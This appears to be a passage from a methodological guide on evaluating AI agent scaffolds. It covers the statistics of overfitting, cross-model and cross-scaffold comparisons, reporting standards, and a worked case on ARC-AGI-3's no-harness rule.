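A builder who tried many versions of a scaffold should also compare the result with plain retries that use the same budget. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* made this comparison on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, where three models solved an average of 67.6% in a plain scaffold. An automatic optimiser then revised the scaffold over five rounds, with access to the test results, and the agents solved 79.0% of the tasks in at least one round. With five independent attempts in the original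 scaffold, they solved 82.0%. The revised scaffold solved only 69.7% in a single attempt, so most of the apparent 11-point gain came from trying five times.

Even the remaining 2.1 points could be chance. The same paper gives two scores for GPT-5.4 mini in the starting scaffold, 59.4% and 56.9%, which differ by 2.5 points even though each is an average of two runs. A builder should therefore rerun both the original and the tuned scaffold several times with new seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. Testers often can't control the seed inside a model service, so in practice they run the tasks again.

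It is best to alternate between the two scaffolds over the same few days, because a model service can change without notice. Kapoor and colleagues report that one provider replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name. They also warn that when a provider refuses a request because of usage limits, some agents fail silently and the evaluation records a wrong answer. A builder who compared last month's run of the original scaffold with this month's run of the tuned one could mistake either effect for an improvement in the scaffold.

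### Calculating the gap on fresh tasks

Suppose the gain is still 12 points when the builder reruns both scaffolds on the original tasks, but only 4 points on 200 new tasks of the same kind. The 8-point gap suggests overfitting, but 200 tasks may be too few to tell.

Since both scaffolds attempt the same tasks, the gain depends only on the tasks where their results differ. Suppose this happens on 20% of the tasks in each set:

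| | 200 public tasks | 200 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Solved only with the tuned scaffold | 32 | 24 |
| Solved only with the original | 8 | 16 |
| Same result with both | 160 | 160 |
| Gain | 12 points | 4 points |

If D is the share of tasks with different results, g is the gain and n is the number of tasks, the standard error of the gain is

√((D − g²)/n)

This is 3.05 points for the public tasks, where D = 0.20 and g = 0.12, and 3.15 points for the new ones, where g = 0.04. The sets contain different tasks, so the standard error of the gap between the two gains is √(3.05² + 3.15²), or about 4.4 points. The gap is 8 points, and its 95% interval, about two standard errors either way, runs from −0.6 to 16.6 points. This interval includes zero, so the gap is not conclusive and the scaffold may not be overfitted. But the builder can't claim that the gain carries over either, because the interval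 for the gain on new tasks also includes zero, running from about −2 to 10 points.

More tasks would narrow these intervals. If the gains stayed at 12 and 4 points, the results would be:

| Public tasks | New tasks | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 4.4 points | −0.6 to 16.6 |
| 200 | 500 | 3.6 points | 0.9 to 15.1 |
| 500 | 500 | 2.8 points | 2.6 to 13.4 |

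A builder usually can't enlarge a public benchmark, but having 500 tasks in the new set alone would be just enough to exclude a gap of zero. With 500 tasks in each set, the gap is clear. A builder planning a test also has to allow for the measured gap being smaller than the true one by chance. If the true gap is eight points, the test needs about 470 tasks in each set to have an 80% chance of finding a gap clearly above zero.

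The calculation assumes the tasks are independent, so the real error is larger if many of them come from the same project. The new tasks also have to leave as much room for improvement as the public ones. If the original scaffold already solves 97% of the new tasks, even a perfect scaffold could gain only three points, so a small gain would be weak evidence of overfitting.

### ARC Prize's agreement test

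ARC Prize uses a similar check before it verifies an outside submission, but it compares scores instead of gains. It runs the submission on a semi-private set, which the public can't see but which outside model providers receive during testing. The semi-private score and the public score must then be close enough:

| Benchmark | Largest difference allowed | Score expected to be higher | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
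| ARC-AGI-1 | 10 points | Public | The public tasks are easier |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3 points | Neither | The two sets are about equally hard |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 15 points | Semi-private | The public games are harder |

How to interpret a higher public score depends on whether the public tasks are easier or harder than the others. They are easier on ARC-AGI-1, so an honest submission could well score six points higher on them. The same gap would be suspicious on ARC-AGI-3, where the public games are harder and should produce the lower score.

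But ARC Prize limits the size of the difference between the public and semi-private scores, regardless of which is higher. Suppose an ordinary scaffold would score eight points higher on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3, and an overfitted one scores ten points higher on the public games. The overfitted scaffold's submission passes despite an 18-point shift in favour of the public games. Running the original scaffold on both sets as well would reveal the shift, because the difference in difficulty between the sets affects both scaffolds.

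A narrow limit can also reject honest submissions. With 100 tasks in each set and a true pass rate of 50% on both, chance alone would put the scores more than three points apart over half the time. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run, so it doesn't reduce this noise by averaging.

A scaffold fitted to both the public and semi-private sets would score similarly on them, so close agreement doesn't prove the work was honest. ARC Prize therefore monitors the gap between the two scores over time. If the gap narrows, the semi-private tasks may have leaked, or developers may have begun to overfit to them.

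### Two rounds of tuning on Terminal-Bench

The earlier comparison of GEPA's lessons with Meta Harness's repairs was the first half of a longer experiment, in which Wang and colleagues tested whether an optimiser can keep improving an agent as new tasks arrive. In the first phase, each optimiser tuned its own copy of the agent on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 with a time limit of 900 seconds. The researchers then added 10 hard tasks with a limit of 1,800 seconds and tested the scaffolds on all 22 before any further tuning. In the second phase, the optimisers could tune on all 22. Each optimiser had 200 trial runs per phase.

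| Scaffold | All 22 tasks, after phase 1 | All 22 tasks, after phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 54.5% | 72.7% |
| Meta Harness | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 72.7% | 77.3% |

Despite its gain on the first 12 tasks, GEPA scored 2.3 points below the original scaffold across all 22 tasks. The researchers call this negative transfer, but with two attempts per task, 2.3 points is one run out of 44, so the figure shows only that the earlier gain had disappeared. It also combines the 12 familiar tasks with ten new ones, which hides GEPA's larger drop on the new tasks, so a tester should report results on new tasks separately.

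GEPA's score rose to 72.7% once it could tune on all the tasks, and its prompt grew from 103 lines to 195. By then the ten added tasks had become development tasks, so this score isn't evidence that the second round of tuning carries over to new tasks. The researchers would have needed a third set of tasks to test that.

After the first phase of Meta Harness, its general repairs also seemed to help on the new tasks. But the researchers report that every new candidate in the second phase did worse than the existing scaffold. A builder in that position should keep the existing one.

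RELAI-VCL, the researchers' own optimiser, scored best in both phases. It rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already solve. Wang and colleagues suggest that this rule also filters out narrow tricks, because a change that helps with one task without harming the others is more likely to be a general improvement. This is plausible, but the optimisers also differed in other ways, and the researchers acknowledge that their experiment can't rule out other explanations.

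### A larger positive result

The most convincing evidence of gains on unseen tasks comes from *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). To measure how well language models improve scaffolds, separately from how well those models solve tasks, the researchers had one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, attempt all the tasks. Nine other models each tried to improve the same simple scaffold around it.

Each of the nine had up to 20 rounds and 48 hours. It could test its changes on 160 validation tasks from five benchmarks and read the results and logs. The researchers then froze the last version of its scaffold and ran it on 448 other tasks from the same benchmarks. The same model always attempted the tasks, so any differences in the final score came from the scaffolds or from chance.

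The starting scaffold had only a command line and a tool for submitting answers. This table compares it with the best of the nine, which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote, and with a combination of scaffolds that people had designed for each kind of work:

| Scaffold | Search | Office work | General tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's scaffold | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
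| Scaffolds designed by people | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

About four-fifths of the 16.6-point overall gain came from the search tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol had added tools for searching the web and reading pages, which almost any search task needs, so it isn't surprising that the gain carried over to new search tasks. The gain on general tasks is much less certain, because it amounts to seven tasks out of 64 and the researchers ran the experiment only once.

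By contrast, the optimiser in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* produced no average gain on held-out Terminal-Bench tasks. The researchers suggest that a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks that current models can solve there. Tuning may carry over best when it adds something that many tasks need and the original scaffold lacks, but this explanation is tentative because the two studies differ in many other ways.

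The same paper reports gains on long computer games. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, averaged 54.7 on five games when it revised its scaffold, up from 48.3 when it revised only its solution. These results don't show that a scaffold's gain carries over, because the agent revised its scaffold separately for each game while working on it, and the researchers counted the best score it reached.

The gains in *Evo-Bench* are probably larger than they would be on the complete benchmarks. Before the experiment, Huang and colleagues ran 12 scaffolds on 2,329 candidate tasks. They dropped 397 tasks on which the generally better scaffolds did no better, and favoured those where the choice of scaffold mattered most. This selection makes the benchmark better at distinguishing scaffolds but less representative of ordinary work.

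Some of the improvement on the validation tasks also did not carry over to the held-out tasks, although the researchers had matched the two sets for difficulty. After every round, they recorded each model's best validation score so far, and they averaged these scores over the whole run. For all nine models, this average was higher than the final held-out score, by 3.8 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8 for Qwen3.7-Max. Overfitting may explain part of the difference, but luck also raises a best score, and some models made their scaffolds worse in later rounds.

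### Another benchmark and another model

GPT-5.6 Sol's scaffold also shows why held-out tasks from the same benchmark may not be enough. *Evo-Bench* includes two benchmarks of office work, and the scaffold has separate instructions for each. For APEX-Agents, the model must record the file, page or spreadsheet cell where it found each piece of evidence. For GDPval, it must create the requested file, reopen it and inspect the result. Both sets of instructions would help on new tasks from these two benchmarks, but possibly neither would suit a third office benchmark. Huang and colleagues criticise the scaffold for sorting tasks by domain instead of finding methods that work for all of them.

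The builder has to choose the other benchmark carefully, because two benchmarks in the same field can measure different abilities. Kapoor and colleagues compared model rankings on a sample of SWE-bench tasks and on USACO, a set of programming contest problems. The rank correlation was only 0.09, where 1 would mean an identical order. A better tool for searching large repositories could help a lot on SWE-bench and not at all on USACO, which has no large repositories to search. That result would count against a claim that the tool improves programming in general, but to test whether it improves bug fixing, the builder needs another benchmark of bug fixes.

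To test whether a tuned scaffold is fitted to one model, the builder switches to a different model and, without changing the scaffold, compares it with the original again. *HarnessCompass* reports a gain that carried over, as the scaffold tuned with GPT-5.4 also helped Claude Sonnet 4.6.

In *Evo-Bench*, Huang and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with two other models and had two of the scaffold writers start again for each. The overall score rose every time, in one case from 13.9 to 29.2. The researchers conclude that the scaffolds contain generally useful methods and don't merely compensate for one model's faults. But each model received a scaffold tuned for it, so the results show only that the tuning procedure works with several models, and a finished scaffold might still fail with a different one.

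The overall score can also rise while the score on one kind of task falls sharply. When Qwen3.7-Max tuned a scaffold for GLM-5.2, the overall score rose from 38.0 to 42.7, but the score on general tasks fell from 73.4 to 46.9, a loss of 17 tasks out of 64. After swapping the model, a builder should therefore check each kind of task separately, and do so on new tasks.

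## Comparing models across scaffolds and reporting the result

Testing a scaffold with a second model shows whether it helps more than just the model its builder used. To compare the models themselves, a tester can use a crossed design, which runs every model in every scaffold on the same tasks with the same budget. Such data used to be rare. When Kapoor and colleagues set up the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, they found that four or more of their models had been tested in the same scaffold on only two of their nine benchmarks.

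### A two-by-two example

Suppose a team runs models A and B on 300 tasks, in a minimal scaffold and in a tuned one:

| | Minimal scaffold | Tuned scaffold | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 66% | 63% |
| Model B | 55% | 70% | 62.5% |
| Average | 57.5% | 68% | 62.75% |

Model A leads by 5 points in the minimal scaffold, and model B leads by 4 in the tuned one. The team can calculate three effects from the table:

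- The average effect of the model is 63 − 62.5, or half a point in favour of A.
- The average effect of the scaffold is 68 − 57.5, or 10.5 points in favour of the tuned one.
- The interaction is the difference between the two models' gains. B gains 15 points from the tuned scaffold and A gains 6, so the interaction is 9 points.

A different model leads clearly in each scaffold, and the tuned scaffold adds 6 points to one model's score and 15 to the other's. From the average effects alone, a reader would conclude that the models are equally good and that the tuned scaffold adds about ten points to either. If one model ran in the minimal scaffold and the other in the tuned one, the model in the tuned scaffold would come out ahead, B by 10 points or A by 11.

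An interaction can leave the ranking unchanged. If B had scored 45% and 60%, the interaction would still be 9 points, but A would lead in both scaffolds. The ranking reverses only if the interaction is larger than A's lead in the first scaffold.

Proving a reversal also takes more data than proving an interaction. Suppose any two of these runs differ on 20% of the tasks. If we use the standard error for paired results from the previous section and treat the two gains as independent, the 95% interval for the interaction runs from about 2 to 16 points. The interval for A's lead in the minimal scaffold runs from 0 to 10, and the interval for B's lead in the tuned scaffold runs from −1 to 9. The team can say that B gains more from the tuned scaffold than A, but it can't yet say that which model is better depends on the scaffold.

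With more models and scaffolds, each combination has its own interaction. Yao and colleagues calculate it as

I = (score of the combination) − (model's average) − (scaffold's average) + (overall average)

A negative value means the model did worse in that scaffold than the two averages predict. On the general tasks, Kimi-K3 scored about 7 points below this prediction in Claude Code, and Qwen3.8-27B scored about 24 points below it in Goose, another open-source agent.

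### Keeping the conditions equal

Equal budgets are hard to arrange because scaffolds use very different numbers of tokens for the same job. When Dan and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds on SWE-Bench Pro V2, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in the coding agent Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. A tight token limit would have cut off many more mini-SWE-agent runs than Pi runs. It is usually best to set a limit that few runs reach and to report the cost of each combination of model and scaffold beside its score.

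Dan and colleagues gave every attempt 50 minutes. If an attempt ran out of time or crashed without a passing grade, they repeated it once on less crowded machines and counted the second result. Rerunning these failures probably raises scores slightly, but the rule was the same for all nine combinations. The researchers also repaired some task containers where Pi or OpenCode wouldn't install. Even so, 13 attempts failed because these two scaffolds supplied a different version of Node (the program that runs JavaScript) than the grader used.

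Products often come with settings for their developer's own models. *kw-bench* (2026) describes a test of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in four scaffolds. Claude Code had no built-in value for the size of this model's context window, so the tester had to set it to a million tokens by hand, and also had to redirect Claude Code's helper models to DeepSeek. OpenCode needed neither change. With the default settings, the comparison would have been unfair to Claude Code even though every scaffold nominally ran the same model.

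A full crossed design is expensive. The nine combinations on SWE-Bench Pro V2 took 5,778 runs. A tester with less money can still learn something by crossing two models with two scaffolds, which Zhang and colleagues consider the smallest valid design.

### Large effects and small ones

Published comparisons disagree widely about how much the scaffold matters. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), Starace registered the hypotheses in advance and tested five models on GAIA, whose questions combine web search with reasoning. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues used CORE-Bench, where agents run the code from scientific papers to reproduce their results. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models on command-line tasks. The table compares these studies with some discussed earlier. Zhang and colleagues collected the table's figures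 for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and Epoch AI.

| Source | Models | Scaffolds | Tasks | Largest gap for one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, o4-mini | 2 | 50 from SWE-bench Verified | Nearly 48 points |
| Nadgir and colleagues | 3 | 3 for each model | 39 from CORE-Bench | 44 points |
| Starace | 5 | 3 | GAIA, levels 1 and 2 | 28 points |
| Epoch AI | GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking | Several | SWE-bench Verified | 11 points for GPT-5, 15 for Kimi |
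| Zhang and colleagues | 3 | 3 | 100 from SWE-bench Verified | 13 points |
| Vats and Golev | 2 | 3 | 50 from Terminal-Bench Pro | 8 points |
| Dan and colleagues | 3 | 3 | 642 from SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 7.5 points |

The last column exaggerates the typical effect, because the largest of several gaps is partly luck, especially with only 39 or 50 tasks. In the study by Vats and Golev, all the other gaps were small enough to be chance. But a gap of 44 points, or 17 of the 39 tasks on CORE-Bench, is too large to be explained by luck.

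### Why the results disagree

Scaffolds differ in how closely they fit the benchmark. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks with SWE-agent, which has special editing commands, and 34% with a generalist scaffold in which the model acts by writing Python. All three scaffolds in the SWE-Bench Pro V2 comparison are general coding agents, so the gaps there should be smaller.

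A purpose-built scaffold doesn't reliably help, though. *APEX-Accounting* compares a plain loop with a scaffold designed for accounting, using eight models on 160 tasks. Only Grok-4.5 clearly improved with the accounting scaffold, gaining 7.5 points on a score that gives partial credit, and even it did worse on a quarter of the tasks.

CORE-Agent, a scaffold designed for CORE-Bench, had opposite effects on two strong models. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in CORE-Agent, compared with 92.3% in Claude Code and 82.1% in OpenCode. GPT-5.4 solved only 51.3% in CORE-Agent, compared with 94.9% in OpenAI's Codex at the same reasoning effort. Nadgir and colleagues traced much of this gap to GPT-5.4 reading answers from pictures of charts, which it did in 1% of cases in Codex and 56% in CORE-Agent. Reading charts worked well when the code from the paper being reproduced had run without problems.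 When the agent had given up on the code and used a picture instead, it was right only about half the time.

Weaker models tend to depend more on the scaffold. The correlation between a model's average score and the spread of its scores across scaffolds was −0.76 for the ten models that Yao and colleagues tested. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which a model of about two billion parameters scored 0.821 in the paper's own scaffold and 0.271 in the best of three others. In those three scaffolds, 53 of the model's 54 runs stopped within two minutes, although they had at least 90. The model had mostly quit early, which a scaffold can prevent by checking for missing files. Wang and Huang have an interest in this result because the scaffold is their own, but the gap is very large.

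A model's strength doesn't fully explain how well it performs in different scaffolds, as GPT-5.4's trouble in CORE-Agent shows. Starace found that, on the harder GAIA questions, the most capable of the Anthropic models gained the most from structured scaffolds, contrary to the study's prediction.

Easy tasks also hide differences, because they leave little room for improvement. Dan and colleagues list separately how many of the 51 hardest tasks each combination solved (in brackets):

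| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% (43) | 96.6% (44) | 96.4% (44) |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% (45) | 96.0% (41) | 97.7% (45) |
| Inkling | 89.9% (29) | 84.1% (21) | 91.6% (32) |

Inkling's best and worst scaffolds are 7.5 points apart on the full set and 22 points (11 tasks) apart on the hard tasks. GLM-5.3's score hardly changes between scaffolds on either set, so the choice of scaffold probably does have little effect on that model.

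The scaffold's effect also seems to depend on the kind of work. Most of the small effects come from programming tasks with recent models, which have had a lot of training with command lines. On 26 tasks that involve images or other media, Yao and colleagues measured scores of 28.1 for Kimi-K3 in Codex and 72.7 in OpenClaw, a gap several times larger than on their general tasks. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which covers 66 combinations of model and scaffold, found that the best scaffold for a model changed from one benchmark to another. But its budgets were unequal and it ran each task only once, so some of those changes may have other causes.

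Budgets may also affect how much the choice of scaffold matters. Vats and Golev found small gaps in pass rate, but one scaffold used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another, so a tight token limit would presumably have widened the gaps. Zhang and colleagues, who stopped every run after 50 steps, found larger effects than Dan and colleagues, who set no step limit. The difference in limits may be one reason, but neither group tested this.

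Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of statistic. Dan and colleagues report that the task explains 32% of the variance in their results, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. This sounds as if the scaffold hardly mattered. But the variance here is that of single attempts, which count as 1 if they succeed and 0 if they fail. For an overall pass rate p, it equals

p(1 − p)

Most of this variance comes from differences between tasks and from chance, which leaves only a small share for anything else.

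By the same calculation, the scaffold explains only about 0.7% of the variance in single attempts in Zhang and colleagues' grid, even though the best and worst scaffolds differed by ten points. The three scaffolds averaged 53.2%, 58.0% and 63.2%, so the variance of those averages is about 0.0017. The overall pass rate, p, was 58%, so the total variance, p(1 − p), is 0.243. The share of variance is useful for planning how many tasks to run, but a reader who wants to know how far a score could move needs the difference in points.

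### Does the scaffold matter more than the model?

Zhang and colleagues argue that it often does. They limit the claim to long tasks and to models of similar strength, and say that in this situation the variance due to the scaffold is often "comparable to or larger than" the variance due to the model. To test this, they ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 twice on each of 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks in three scaffolds:

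| Model | Bare scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

They measured the effect of changing the scaffold by calculating the variance of each row and averaging the three results. They did the same with the columns to measure the effect of changing the model. The scaffold effect was 7.8 times the model effect.

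The choice of models and scaffolds has a lot to do with this ratio. Zhang and colleagues picked the three models because their scores on a coding leaderboard were close together, so the variance between models was bound to be small. The bare scaffold had no retries and no way to recover from errors, which made the variance between scaffolds larger. The same calculation on other published scores gives much lower ratios:

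| Scores | Models | Scaffolds | Scaffold variance ÷ model variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, all scaffolds | 3 | 3 | 7.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues, without the bare scaffold | 3 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Yao and colleagues, without the two locally run models | 8 | 7 | 1.0 |
| Yao and colleagues, all models | 10 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Dan and colleagues, all tasks | 3 | 3 | 0.2 |

The eight models in the third row are a fair test of the claim, because their average scores are within five points of each other and the scaffolds are real products. For these models, the scaffold mattered about as much as the model. The last two rows include clearly weaker models, so the claim doesn't cover them, but they show how quickly the ratio drops when models differ in strength.

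Zhang and colleagues also count how often two models swap ranks between two scaffolds, and find six reversals in nine comparisons. Six is the most that three models and three scaffolds can produce, since at least two of the scaffolds must agree on which of any two models is better. But the count adds little to the case, because chance alone would produce 4.5 reversals on average if the models were equally good, and some of the reversals depend on leads of half a point, or one run out of 200.

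On this evidence, the scaffold can matter as much as the model, and sometimes more, when someone is choosing among models of similar strength, but this shouldn't be extended to models in general. Zhang and colleagues' practical advice doesn't depend on the ratio, because even a three-point scaffold effect can reverse the order of two close models.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, in *Just a Wrapper?*, also conclude that scaffolds explain more than models, but they hold cost constant, so a scaffold that reaches the same pass rate for less money counts as better. Using data on 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, they predicted each score from its benchmark and cost, and found that adding the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the model did. Scaffolds can matter in this analysis even if their pass rates differ little. In the most extreme cases, switching scaffolds made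 the same accuracy about 100 times cheaper. The estimate is rough, since most of the scaffolds ran on only one benchmark and the comparison depends heavily on the leaderboard's generalist scaffold.

Their findings on how scaffolds and models interact are more useful for comparing models. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, the benchmark's own scaffold consistently made models more accurate and cheaper to run than the generalist scaffold did. On GAIA, the specialised scaffold helped some models and harmed others. Across all the benchmarks, the two patterns were about equally common.

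An average over models can hide such interactions. In Liu and Han's tests, the average gap between scaffolds was close to zero. But on the 45 hardest tasks, each of the three scaffolds had the highest pass rate with two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied for the highest with the seventh. With only 45 tasks and one run of each, much of that order is probably due to chance. On their larger set of tasks, eight of the 12 gaps for individual models were within five points.

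Matching each model with its best scaffold may not help much in practice. Yao and colleagues used one set of tasks to choose a scaffold for each model, then tested those choices on other tasks. Compared with using the same scaffold for every model, this raised the share of fully completed tasks by about 2.6 percentage points and left the average score almost unchanged.

### Rankings and absolute scores

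A scaffold that adds ten points to every model's score changes all the scores but not the ranking, so one would expect a change of scaffold to affect rankings less than scores.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) uses data from eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds to test whether evaluators can save money by running only some of a benchmark's tasks and predicting the full result. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in scores, but only 65% for agents whose scaffold was not in the data used to set up the prediction. Even for those agents, the predicted ranking put about 90% of pairs in the right order.

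This supports using shorter benchmarks to rank agents. It doesn't show that a model's rank in one scaffold predicts its rank in another, because Ndzomga compared each agent's result on some tasks with its result on all of them, in the same scaffold.

Gundlach and colleagues tested this directly using Kendall's τ, a measure of rank correlation, and found mixed results. The chance that two randomly chosen models keep their order when the scaffold changes is (τ + 1)/2. Most pairs of scaffolds preserved the ranking moderately well, and on SciCode the ranking was largely preserved. On GAIA, τ was only 0.17, so two models had about a 58% chance of keeping their order, compared with 50% if the rankings were unrelated. On CORE-Bench Hard, the rankings in CORE-Agent and Claude Code were negatively correlated.

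The scores of Yao and colleagues suggest that large gaps between models tend to remain when the scaffold changes, while the order of models a point or two apart usually changes. Some of those small gaps were noise to begin with. GPT-5.6 Sol came first in six of the seven scaffolds and second in the other, and Gemma-4-31B scored below all eight hosted models in every scaffold. The order of the models in between changed a lot. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, was second of the ten models in Codex and eighth in OpenClaw.

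Rankings can change even without an agent scaffold. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) tested 12 models on 3,679 questions under 26 combinations of answer format and scoring method. Four of the models each ranked first under at least one combination. These settings are simpler than those of an agent scaffold, but they also let a tester influence which model tops a leaderboard through choices that each seem reasonable.

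### What a report must state

A published agent score should come with enough information for readers to judge what it measures and how far it might change:

- the exact version of the model, its reasoning effort and the interface used to reach it
- the name and version of the scaffold, with any settings the tester changed
- the tools, including whether the agent had network access, and the rules for memory and retries
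- the budget for each attempt, and how many runs reached it
- the number of attempts per task, and how the final answer was chosen from them
- who tuned the scaffold, with which model and on which tasks
- how many variants they tried
- the number of tasks in the final test, and the margin of error
- the same model's score in a minimal scaffold on the same tasks

Zhang and colleagues propose a standard form for part of this, called a Harness Card. Its seven headings are execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability, verification and governance. The form describes a finished scaffold in useful detail, but none of the headings covers how its maker tuned it.

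The score in a minimal scaffold shows how much the tuned scaffold added. Readers can also compare that score with other models' results, as long as everyone used the same version of the minimal scaffold. Zhu and colleagues point to graphics processor tests, where testers don't compare scores from different reference machines.

Testers should also disclose any interest in the result. *kw-bench* states that one of the four scaffolds it compares is its author's own, and lists the version and settings of each.

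The two-by-two example shows what this standard does to a typical announcement. Suppose the team that tuned the scaffold writes:

> With Model B, our agent scores 70% on SWE-bench Verified, ten points ahead of Model A.

A version that meets the standard would be longer:

> Model B (3 August 2026 version, high reasoning effort, developer's own interface) solved 70% of 300 SWE-bench Verified tasks in our scaffold, version 2.1, and 55% in mini-SWE-agent, version 2.4.6. Model A (12 July 2026 version, with the same effort and its own developer's interface) solved 66% and 60% respectively. Model B leads by 4 points in our scaffold (95% interval −1 to 9), and Model A leads by 5 points in mini-SWE-agent (0 to 10). Our scaffold adds a file editor, a linter and a limit on output length to the command line. It keeps the whole conversation and doesn't retry failed tasks. Each model attempted each task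 once in each scaffold, without network access and with a limit of two million tokens, which fewer than 1% of runs reached. We tuned our scaffold with Model B on the other 200 tasks, which come from different projects. We tried 20 variants and froze the best one before running the 300 tasks.

The ten-point lead in the announcement came from comparing Model B in the tuned scaffold with Model A in the minimal one. When both models use the same scaffold, the lead is at most four points and could be chance. The team also tuned the scaffold with Model B, which gave it an advantage, so a buyer who plans to use a different scaffold has no good reason to prefer Model B.

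## A worked case: ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, much of the press printed a comparison with the same fault as that announcement. After OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, reports compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two models had run in different scaffolds. OpenAI and ARC Prize had disagreed since July about what a scaffold for this benchmark may do, and they published enough scores, costs and reasons for an outsider to check both sides' claims.

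### The games and the score

The games come without instructions. At each turn, the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and chooses one action, such as pressing one of up to five keys or clicking a cell. The first level is easy, and later levels combine the rules that earlier ones introduced. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept the game only if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt.

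The score depends on how many actions the model needs, so it is not a pass rate. If a typical successful person took h actions on a level and the model took a, the level is worth

(h/a)²

up to a cap slightly above 1. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first makes up 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A model that completes only the first three levels, as efficiently as people do, gets 6/15, or 40%, for that game. If it needs twice as many actions, it gets a quarter of that, or 10%.

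A scaffold can therefore raise the score without completing more levels. *Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) describes a test of Gemini 3.1 Pro in two scaffolds on the 25 public games. The Continual Harness scaffold, which saves useful routines as small programs and reuses them, completed 64 levels and scored 20.54%. Hermes, which mostly wrote code, used it once and discarded it, completed 70 levels but scored 8.25%. On the levels they completed, Hermes took 15.3 times as many actions as people, and Continual Harness took 1.48 times as many. Hermes had a higher limit on actions, which probably helped it complete more levels.

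### The rule of March 2026

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, it announced that the official leaderboard would use no "harness", meaning that every model would get the same short prompt and no tools. The best model at release, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% by the paper's revised figures.

ARC Prize wants the official score to measure how close models are to general intelligence, which it takes to mean coping with problems that nobody prepared the system for. Its human testers had no training, advice or tools, so it wanted models to start the same way. It also argues in *ARC-AGI-3* that a custom scaffold contains its designers' intelligence, and that even the choice of which tools to offer can raise the score. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize and designed the benchmark, made a similar argument on social media, reported in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to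 any AI that matches untrained humans*. He sees no reason why a truly general AI should need hand-made help with games that ordinary people solve without any.

On a discussion forum, momom2 objected to the rule in *momom2's Shortform*, comparing it to refusing chain-of-thought reasoning on ARC-AGI-1, and predicted that the games would become easy once training taught models to build their own scaffolds. Astra later came close to building its own in PRO-LONG, a scaffold from one of ARC Prize's testing partners that lets the model run code. For a maze game, it wrote a program to find its way, then added others for combat and for predicting where the guards would walk. No person supplied these strategies, so the objection about designers' intelligence is weaker here. But the human testers couldn't run code, and ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

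"No harness" can't be literally true either, since a program still has to select what the model sees on each turn. The prompt told models that their entire reply would carry over to the next turn. This memory rule kept whatever the model wrote in its reply but, as OpenAI later discovered, lost its private reasoning. ARC Prize has since changed the prompt. Its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, which announced a new record of 1.5%, linked to a revision that explicitly invites models to leave themselves notes. The March and summer scores therefore come from slightly different scaffolds.

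### The test at Duke University

To support the rule, ARC Prize cites a test with researchers at Duke University. The researchers built a scaffold when they could see only three of the games (ls20, ft09 and vc33). A plain list of past grids soon fills the context window, so their scaffold lets the model write Python code to search the record of its earlier moves. ARC Prize then tried the scaffold on all the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score on a version of TR87 from 0% to 97.1%, but on BP35 the model scored 0% with and without it.

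The scaffold worked almost perfectly on one game and not at all on the other, but by ARC Prize's own account, both games were new to the researchers. TR87 is not among the three games they had. The result is evidence of uneven transfer, but it doesn't show that the scaffold worked only on games its builders knew. ARC Prize nevertheless concludes that success on seen games does not translate to unseen ones, and The Decoder describes the result as a contrast between a known game and an unfamiliar one.

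ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* suggests the same conclusion. The Duke researchers' entry reports a score of 50.2% on the 25 public games. Even with a perfect score on the three games they knew, they would have needed to average about 43% on the other 22 to reach that total. The 50.2% is self-reported, and the team may have adjusted the scaffold after seeing more games.

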